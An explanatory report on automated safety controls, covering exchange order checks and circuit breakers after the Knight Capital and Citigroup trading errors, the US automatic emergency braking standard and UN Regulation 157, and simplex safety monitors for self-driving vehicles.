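Under cancellation on disconnection, an exchange automatically cancels a firm's orders when the link between them fails. Without the link, the firm can't update its orders, and other traders could take advantage of out-of-date prices. RTS 7 requires members to test this function before they connect or make a substantial change to their systems, but it does not specify how long the link must be down before the exchange cancels the orders. If the exchange acts too quickly, a brief network fault can needlessly remove a market maker's prices. The function would not have helped Knight,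 whose connection worked throughout.

### Knight's influence on the rules

The main American rule predates Knight's failure, though the failure often gets the credit for pushing exchanges toward automated controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash that May, and named erroneous orders caused by "computer malfunction or human error" as one of the risks. The SEC published the final rule in November 2010. According to the SEC order against Knight, brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest from the end of November 2011.

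Exchanges were already enforcing the rule before Knight failed. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, cites a case that Nasdaq settled with the broker Jefferies in December 2011. The European Commission had already proposed the law behind RTS 6 and RTS 7 in October 2011, and neither regulation mentions Knight in its long opening list of reasons.

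There is better evidence for the narrower claim that Knight's failure drew attention to kill switches and to the reliability of trading software. Two days after the failure, Schapiro, the SEC's chair, asked staff to speed up work they had already begun on a rule for exchanges' own systems. She also asked them to organise the October roundtable at which executives discussed kill switches. Some American exchanges later offered kill switches to members, but the SEC did not add a requirement for them to Rule 15c3-5. When its staff gave examples in 2014 of recent measures against erroneous trading, they listed single-stock circuit breakers, price bands, clearer rules for cancelling trades and a ban on placeholder quotes at absurd prices, but not kill switches.

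The rule that Schapiro wanted to speed up became Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. It requires exchanges and certain other important market operators to test and maintain their systems. WilmerHale saw similarities between the proposal and the SEC's findings about how Knight had installed and tested its code. But the proposal covered brokers only if they ran sufficiently large trading venues. It would not have covered a broker merely for sending orders to exchanges, as Knight's router did. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew that proposal in June 2025.

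Knight's case may have most directly affected how brokers read the existing rule. WilmerHale pointed out that the SEC had not issued formal guidance, so brokers could learn from the October 2013 order what the agency expected. The SEC wanted them to check orders at the last point before sending them to the market.

### Citigroup's basket order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how Citigroup's controls handled these orders.

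The first check was an on-screen field that normally showed the order's value. The feed that supplied the index price was down, and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. This looked right to the trader, who did not check the other fields that showed the correct total.

Citigroup's order-entry system had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. At 8:56 a.m. it displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, and the rest were soft. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading the full list. Another window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

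| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders, and lost $48 million. A broad European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

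The soft blocks stopped none of the orders. One had a threshold of $100 million for the whole basket, and the order was more than 4,000 times that size. But because the price feed was down, the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. The window also listed warnings about orders that the system would cancel anyway together with warnings that needed a decision.

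The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each stock separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. A basket of 349 stocks could therefore reach almost $700 billion without breaking the $2 billion limit on any of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped every order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is still almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it stops only the largest mistakes.

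Further automatic controls acted once selling had started. Most of the 242 suspensions came from limits on message rates. Another control, which suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 15% since the order arrived, suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile. The change made sense as a way to avoid false halts, but Citigroup did not review it until after the error, two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more orders. Citigroup's execution algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day.

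The staff who monitored trading did not stop the orders. The execution system issued 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, but the alerts did not block anything. The team that normally handled them was on leave. The team covering for it did not pass them on, and was phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts it should have received, sent an e-mail about the problem at 9:31. By then the trader had cancelled the orders, having found the error at 9:07 while checking a colleague's work and succeeded in cancelling at 9:10:30 after several attempts. Detection took about ten of the nearly 14 minutes of halt latency.

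In May 2024 the FCA fined the Citigroup company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

Soft blocks are still useful because some unusual orders are genuine, but it matters who can release them. At Citigroup, the person who had made the mistake could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. FINRA recommends that brokers give staff written steps to follow, record the reason for each release and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. RTS 6 is stricter. A firm can submit an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade, after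 the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

### Guidance of 2025 and 2026

Linklaters' *MiFID II*, another law firm's note, also links the crash of May 2022 to a wider review in 2024, in which ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on the results. Under the briefing, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing is not binding, but CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA had also proposed new technical standards in April 2025, including some on circuit breakers, as Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers* (2025) reported. The circuit-breaker standards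 concern halts by trading venues more than controls on one firm.

According to ESMA (2026), the 2026 briefing touches on AI because firms now use it widely in algorithmic trading. Linklaters reports that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Such an explanation helps a supervisor judge a model but does not stop an order.

SEC staff stated explicitly in 2014 that the older pre-trade controls cover orders from both people and computers. An LLM trading agent's orders must therefore pass its broker's checks even if the agent has no limits of its own. However, these checks cannot detect that the model has misread the news and is buying the wrong share in a normal amount.

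## Rules that pause a stock or a whole market

Orders that pass every check at the firm and the broker can still move prices sharply. Exchanges' circuit breakers respond to such moves, whoever caused them.

### From the crash of 1987 to the flash crash of 2010

American exchanges created the first market-wide circuit breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, a feedback loop drove much of the fall, as lower prices frightened traders into selling, which lowered prices again. The 1988 rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. Exchanges later switched to percentages because 250 points was about 12% of the Dow when it stood near 2,000, but only about 3% at 8,000, a level it reached in 1997.

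These circuit breakers did not trigger during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9% at its worst. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The staffs traced the crash to a fund manager's program that was selling E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell later at a price fixed now. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold them aggressively for three. Their selling added to the volume, so the program sold faster. For the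 next minute and a half, they mostly traded the contracts among themselves because few longer-term buyers were left. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At 2:45:28, CME, the exchange group that runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its "stop logic" was meant for cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next order's level. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, explains that the pause lets traders enter new orders to match the waiting stop-loss orders. When trading resumed, buying increased and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index.

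CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally. The timing supports this, but it was a single event and CME was defending its own system. If the pause did turn prices, it probably did so by giving buyers time to arrive, since the seller's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. FIA also reports that the gap between bids and offers quickly returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

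Shares kept trading during the futures pause. A second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about 2:45, and some shares traded for a penny against placeholder quotes. ForexLive (2010) reports that from 2:44 the NYSE's public quotes for 1,665 securities ran at least five to 20 seconds late. A halt that relied on those quotes could have started after CME's pause had ended. An official advisory committee concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

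### Limit Up-Limit Down

Regulators first responded with the single-stock circuit breakers that paused five stocks during Knight's failure. These acted only after the price had moved. Their replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses the stock if the price stays at the edge of the band.

The SEC approved LULD as a pilot on 31 May 2012, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites an SEC release of the same date on today's market-wide thresholds. Knight failed two months later, so its failure cannot have prompted either decision. Both sets of rules took effect in 2013.

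LULD starts from a reference price. After the open, this is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, as NYSE explains. Data processors, which combine quotes and trades from all the exchanges, set the band a fixed percentage above and below it. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the percentages, which depend on the previous day's closing price:

| Previous close | Tier 1 (mostly large companies) | Tier 2 (most other stocks) |
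|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less. In their 2025 review, the operators found no need to change the bands.

A stock enters a "limit state" when the lowest asking price equals the bottom of the band or the highest bid equals the top. A single odd lot, usually an order for fewer than 100 shares, cannot cause this. Once the stock is in a limit state, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders quoted at the limit. If any are left, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on every exchange. It can extend the pause for another five minutes, according to LULD Plan, the operators' website.

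Suppose that a faulty program starts selling a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The band runs from $95 to $105. Heavy selling begins. |
| 11:00:02 | No buyers are left at $95 or above, and the lowest offer is $95. The limit state begins. |
| 11:00:17 | Some of the shares offered at $95 remain unsold. The main exchange pauses the stock. |
| 11:05:17 | The exchange reopens the stock with an auction, which sets a price of $98. |
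| After the auction | The reference price is $98 and the band runs from $93.10 to $102.90. |

If buyers had taken all the shares offered at $95 by 11:00:16, trading would have continued without a pause. According to the Federal Register (2013), the designers meant the pauses for "more fundamental price moves" rather than erroneous trades or momentary shortages of buyers. The 15 seconds help distinguish between them, because buyers should respond quickly to a mistaken price but not to a drop caused by bad news. Few people can judge a price in that time, so the test depends mostly on other trading programs.

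The LULD band blocks a sale at $94 immediately, but the pause takes at least 15 seconds to start. The main exchange may also pause a stock in a "straddle state", for instance when the highest bid has dropped below the band while the lowest offer is still inside it. That pause is at the exchange's discretion, so it has no fixed delay.

The reopening auction collects orders and matches as many as possible at a single price. According to NYSE, exchanges changed these automated auctions to cope with extreme volatility, including by limiting the reopening price. Without such limits, a few unbalanced orders could reopen a stock at an absurd price, and the price band would then move to that price.

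A bad reference price can also cause false halts. Until 2016, if a stock did not trade in the opening auction, its first reference price was the midpoint between the opening bid and offer. For a thinly traded stock, that midpoint could be far from any realistic price. The exchanges replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close, a change that did not require wider bands. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent.

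### Market-wide halts in the United States

The market-wide circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds:

- A fall of 7% (Level 1) stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m.
- A fall of 13% (Level 2) does the same.
- A fall of 20% (Level 3) closes the market for the day, whatever the time.

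Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only once a day. They do not apply after 3:25 p.m., so that the market can hold its normal closing auctions. The rules began as a pilot, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent.

Trading in shares, options and index futures stops as soon as the index reaches the threshold. At its lowest point in the 2010 flash crash, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below its previous close, so today's rules would have stopped the market for 15 minutes. It is hard to say whether that would have been better than a five-second pause, since prices were recovering within minutes.

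Index futures reopen before shares do, 10 minutes after the halt begins, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. During the last five minutes of the share halt, investors can therefore see where futures traders expect the market to reopen.

### Pauses in futures markets

CME's successor to the 2010 stop logic responds more to how fast a price moves than to how far. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a specification for traders' software, the exchange acts when a contract moves by a preset number of ticks (the smallest permitted price steps) within a preset time. *What is Velocity Logic?*, a help page from the trading firm Topstep, gives that time in milliseconds.

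If the order that caused the move is a market order, which accepts any available price, or another type that must trade at once, CME cancels what is left of it and keeps the market open. This is close to an ideal halt, because it stops only that order. Otherwise CME suspends trading in the contract, and often in a group of related contracts. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the suspension.

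When the timer runs out, CME calculates the price at which the waiting orders would trade. If that price is within an expanded range, the market reopens. If not, CME waits for another interval and checks again, up to a preset number of times. CME's specification gives no fixed length for the pause, but Topstep says it lasts two to 10 seconds.

Velocity logic can react to volatility caused by news as well as to mechanical failures, though Topstep compares it to an airbag meant only for the failures. According to Interactive Brokers, it triggered several times in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after an announcement that the US would pause some tariffs. News can move prices as fast as a faulty program can, and a speed threshold does not distinguish between them. However, a false halt of a few seconds does little harm, so CME can use a sensitive trigger.

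CME also has slower "dynamic" circuit breakers that track price moves over the previous 60 minutes. The permitted move is a percentage of the previous day's settlement price, the official end-of-day price. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* puts it at 3.5% for share-index futures overnight. If a contract settled at 6,000, the permitted move is 210 points. If its highest price in the past hour was 6,050, trading pauses when it falls to 5,840. According to CME Group, the pause lasts two minutes, or five seconds near the close, and the 60-minute window then starts afresh. Several such falls could add up to a large loss, but a fixed limit keeps overnight prices within 7% of the reference price. Trading can continue at that limit but not beyond it.

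### Europe, Hong Kong and South Korea

European Union law requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move in a short time. Each venue sets its own thresholds. A typical European volatility interruption starts when the next trade in a share would fall outside a range around the last trade or the last auction price. The venue holds back that trade and switches the share to an auction for a few minutes. There is no EU-wide halt based on an index, so when Citigroup's mistaken basket order hit hundreds of European shares in May 2022, automatic interruptions could act on only one share at a time.

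Hong Kong limits prices instead of fully halting trading. If a major stock is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, it can trade only within a fixed band for the next five minutes, according to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026).

South Korea has automatic halts for single shares, program trading and the whole market. A single share pauses for two minutes if it moves 10% from the previous close, or 3–6% from the last trade, according to Moomoo, a broker. The whole market halts when KOSPI, the main share index, has been at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market* lists further thresholds of 15% and 20%. The 8% and 15% halts last 20 minutes, and the 20% halt closes the market for the day. The second and third halts also require the index to have fallen another 1% since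 the previous halt, so the market cannot stop again the moment it reopens. During the 20-minute halts, investors can cancel orders but cannot enter new ones.

The interruption lasts longer than 20 minutes. On KOSDAQ, the country's second market, Korea Exchange follows the halt with a 10-minute auction, and events on 6 November 2026 suggest that it does the same on KOSPI. The exchange halted KOSPI trading at 9:03 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A 20-minute halt and a 10-minute auction would have ended at 9:33. A separate restriction on program trading, which needs one minute of confirmation, began at 9:34, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026).

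That restriction is called a sidecar. If KOSPI 200 futures stay at least 5% above or below their previous close for one minute, the exchange suspends program buying after a rise, or program selling after a fall, for five minutes. On KOSDAQ, the futures must move 6% and the index itself must also move 3%. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue during the suspension. Afterwards, the exchange processes the suspended orders in the sequence it received them.

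The sidecar is unusual because it applies specifically to automated trading, but its definition of automation is old. Korea Exchange's *Program trading* limits the definition to trades that link shares to futures or options, and trades in baskets of more than 15 KOSPI stocks. It excludes a high-frequency program that trades only one stock.

South Korea's sidecar rules date from 2001. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) notes that the trigger cannot distinguish a real disruption from a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers. Critics quoted by Lee also argue that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and arrive all at once afterwards. The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 but dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what a share is worth.

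### Overnight trading

Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other American exchanges were due to begin overnight trading at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 6 December 2026. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that they will close for only one hour on most weekdays. Private venues already offered overnight trading, which made up 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026. Even a modest order can move the price a long way when so few others are waiting.

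When the NYSE published its *Extended Hours Trading FAQ* (2025), LULD covered only the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds separate bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., also due to start on 6 December. These bands stay fixed all night and are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher.

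If the stock from the earlier example closed at $100 and then rose to $104 by 7:45 p.m., its overnight band would run from $80 to $124.80, compared with a daytime band only $10 wide. The overnight band is wider in percentage terms for cheaper shares, because each limit must be at least $3 from its reference price if the stock closed at $1 or more. A share that closed at $2.50 and did not move afterwards would have no effective lower limit.

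A stock that reaches the edge of its overnight band is not paused automatically. The main exchange can declare a halt if it judges one necessary, but the stock then stays closed for the rest of the session. A halt at 9:30 p.m. would last six and a half hours. The SEC reasons that the stock should reopen when more people are trading.

The exchanges chose this simple design partly to limit the work for data processors, which were already making other changes. In the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), they admit that fixed bands may hold back legitimate price moves and plan to switch to sliding bands after collecting data.

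The new bands and LULD still leave two gaps, from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. The bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can react freely to company news before the market opens. The market-wide circuit breakers work only in the main session. Outside that session, protection against a runaway trading program depends more on the limits that brokers and exchanges place on orders.

### Speeds and blind spots

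| Mechanism | Trigger | Measuring window | Time to act | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LULD | Orders stuck at the edge of a band, usually 5% or 10% from the reference price | Average of the last five minutes | Band at once; pause after 15 seconds | Five minutes, extendable |
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | Since the previous close | At once | 15 minutes; rest of the day at 20% |
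| US overnight bands | Price more than 20% from the reference prices | Fixed each evening | Band at once | No automatic halt |
| CME velocity logic | Preset number of ticks | Milliseconds, according to Topstep | At once | A few seconds |
| CME overnight share-index breaker | Move of 3.5% | Last 60 minutes | At once | Two minutes |
| European volatility interruption | Next trade would leave a preset range | Since the last trade or auction | Before the trade | Usually a few minutes |
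| Hong Kong price band | Next trade beyond a preset distance | Last five minutes | Before the trade | No halt; five minutes of restricted prices |
| Korean market-wide halt | KOSPI down 8%, 15% or 20% | Since the previous close | One minute | 20 minutes; rest of the day at 20% |
| Korean sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures up or down 5% | Since the previous close | One minute | Five minutes, program orders only |

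Because the LULD band follows a moving average, a stock can fall a long way without being paused if it falls slowly enough. If the price falls steadily and trades are evenly spread, the five-minute average equals the price two and a half minutes earlier. A stock with a 5% band can therefore lose almost 2% a minute without reaching its lower limit, or slightly less in practice because the band moves in steps. A $100 stock that lost $1 a minute would be at $70 after half an hour. Its reference price would be $72.50 and its lower limit about $68.90, so LULD would not have paused it.

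Shares of Wizzard Software, a tiny company, quadrupled during Knight's failure, from $3.50 to $14 in 45 minutes, or about 3% a minute. At a steady pace, the price would have stayed about 8% above its five-minute average, just inside the 10% band that LULD now gives such a stock. Real prices move in bursts, so LULD would probably have paused trading at some point, but the price could still have quadrupled.

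Triggers that measure from the previous close count a slow fall in full, but they can miss a fall from a high point during the day. If the S&P 500 rises 3% in the morning, it has to drop almost 10% from there before it is 7% below the previous close.

An index trigger also misses most errors by a single firm, because a stock that makes up 1% of an index can lose half its value and move the index by only 0.5%. LULD tracks each stock separately, so like the single-stock breakers of 2012, it does not measure one firm's combined activity across many stocks.

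These mechanisms all respond to prices, so a faulty program could also buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of a heavily traded stock over an hour, move the price by only 2% and trigger none of them.

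## Emergency braking and safety monitors in vehicles

A vehicle's automatic brake has to act before a collision, so it relies on a prediction that may be wrong, whereas a market circuit breaker can trigger after a price has moved too far. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a backup for a human driver. In a self-driving vehicle, the backup can be a safety monitor, a simpler, separate system that checks the main driving software and can override it.

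### From sensing to braking

AEB systems typically use a camera, a radar or both to find objects ahead and to measure their distance and speed. Software then calculates the time to collision. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions*, a test protocol from Europe's car-safety rating body, defines this as the time left before impact if the car and the object both keep their present speeds:

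time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 20 m/s has two seconds left.

The American rule on AEB, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), describes three responses. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.) The system warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Some manufacturers also divide automatic braking into a partial and a full stage. One early Mercedes-Benz system, from about 2009, used roughly these timings:

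| Stage | Time to collision | Gap when closing at 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.6 s | 52 m |
| Partial braking | 1.6 s | 32 m |
| Full braking | 0.6 s | 12 m if the car has not slowed |

Suppose the car ahead is stationary and the approaching car slows at 4 m/s² under partial braking and 8 m/s² under full braking. The time to collision shrinks more slowly once the approaching car starts to brake, so full braking begins about 1.3 seconds after partial braking, when the cars are less than 9 metres apart. The car still crashes, but at about 31 km/h instead of 72, with less than a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

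The brakes also need time to build up pressure, often a few tenths of a second. If the braking force rises steadily over 0.3 seconds, the car travels about as far as it would if full braking began 0.15 seconds late. At 80 km/h, that adds about three metres.

To avoid a crash completely, the system has to brake earlier. Since the braking distance is v²/(2a), full braking must begin when the time to collision is v/(2a). At 80 km/h and 8 m/s², this is 1.4 seconds. But a driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² can move two metres in about 0.8 seconds at any speed. So for more than half a second, the system must be braking hard while the driver could still steer around the obstacle and may be about to do so. This overlap grows with speed, so false halts are harder to avoid on fast roads than in towns.

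### What the American standard requires

The rule created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) when fully loaded. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to avoid any contact in these track tests:

| Obstacle | Car's speed with no driver braking | Car's speed with driver braking |
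|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that starts to brake | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Not tested |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Not tested |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Not tested |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | Not tested |

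The pedestrian tests use mannequins. The tests that simulate an adult standing in the lane, walking along it or crossing from the right take place in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA added the dark tests because 77% of American pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

In the tests with driver braking, a machine presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) without help from the system. From 100 km/h, a driver braking this hard would need 126 metres to stop, including the distance covered during the one-second delay, so the warning would have to come 4.5 seconds before the collision. If the system raised the deceleration to 7.5 m/s² as soon as the driver touched the pedal, the car would need 79 metres to stop, and the warning could come 2.9 seconds before the collision. A system that adds braking force can therefore warn later and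 give fewer unnecessary warnings.

Outside the tests, the system must brake for vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h, but the standard does not specify how well it must perform at the highest speeds. The tests take place on a dry, clean surface without rain, fog or low sun ahead, so a car that passes could perform much worse on a wet road at dusk.

Two tests, both at 80 km/h, check for unnecessary braking. The car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which can reflect radar, in one test and between two parked cars in the other. The automatic braking must not slow the car by 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more beyond what the driver's own braking would do. The tests cover only two of the many harmless objects that a car meets, and a car could pass while still braking noticeably for no reason. Drivers can't avoid this by permanently switching AEB off, because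 the system must return to its normal setting each time the car starts. The exceptions include police cars, towing and some off-road driving.

### The standard's legal status in late 2026

NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 under a 2021 law that required it to set minimum performance for AEB. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers by 1 September 2030. Car makers asked the agency to reconsider, but in November 2024 NHTSA made only minor changes, such as clarifying the warning signals and correcting a test description.

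The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. Its president had argued that the standard would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without really improving safety. According to a law firm's article, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

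On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate, until September 2031 for most and September 2032 for small ones. Despite its title, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, so the 2029 deadline was still the law in early December 2026.

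NHTSA's reason is that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. It also asked for data on false braking. The agency was more optimistic in 2024, when it wrote that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided collisions in its tests, even at higher speeds than it then used, and concluded that higher performance was practicable. A car can pass many runs without passing every one, so the two findings are compatible, but the standard requires a car to avoid contact at any speed and gap in the specified ranges.

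Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous, in a statement quoted by Jerry Perez in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). New cars would still have AEB during the delay. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2026) that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But the commitment covers only low-speed braking, and NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 40 km/h, beyond its range. The dispute is mainly about how well AEB must work at higher speeds and at night.

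### The trigger for cut-ins in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive the vehicle on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver may look away, so the system cannot rely on the driver to brake after a warning. The regulation therefore specifies which collisions the system must avoid by itself, including some caused by a slower vehicle cutting into the lane.

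The system must avoid such a collision if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

time to collision > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. The clock for both conditions is set by the other vehicle's front wheel, at the moment when it is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The formula matches the braking calculation for AEB. Braking at 6 m/s² to remove the closing speed requires a time to collision of v_rel/(2 × 6), and the remaining 0.35 seconds allows time for the system to react and the brakes to build up force.

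| Closing speed | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

An automated car travelling at 108 km/h must avoid hitting a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead at 72 km/h. A driver who took 1.1 seconds to brake, a typical time for an unexpected object, would need more than 19 metres to avoid a collision. At a gap of 10 metres, the automated system is not required to avoid the collision, but it may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

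The regulation sets the latest point at which braking must succeed, but manufacturers may have the system brake earlier. It counts any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, which must continue until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving without a reset, unlike a household circuit breaker. The regulation has a separate procedure for handing control back to the driver and stopping the vehicle if the driver doesn't respond.

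The system must also avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can. Below 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum following distance that rises with speed, reaching 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds, at 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the system restores it without braking harshly unless there is an emergency.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

In a self-driving vehicle, the planner is the software that decides where to drive and how fast. Engineers can't test every combination of the hundreds of situations it may have to handle. A safety monitor lets them concentrate on the smaller problem of whether the next movement leaves the vehicle able to avoid a crash.

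The usual design, called a simplex architecture, has four parts: the complex planner, a simple checker, a simple backup controller and a switch. Many times a second, they go through the same cycle:

1. The planner proposes a movement, such as continuing at 30 m/s.
2. The checker calculates whether the backup controller could still brake safely after that movement.
3. If it could, the switch passes the planner's command to the steering and brakes.
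4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup controller, which brakes.
5. Once the planner's proposals are safe again, the switch can return control to it.

If the vehicle starts in a safe state and the checker keeps it out of any state from which the backup controller could not save it, the vehicle stays safe however bad the planner's proposals are. Engineers then need to prove only that the checker, the backup controller and the switch are correct, and they can change the planner without repeating the proof. Knight lacked a comparison of incoming and outgoing orders, which would have worked in a similar way.

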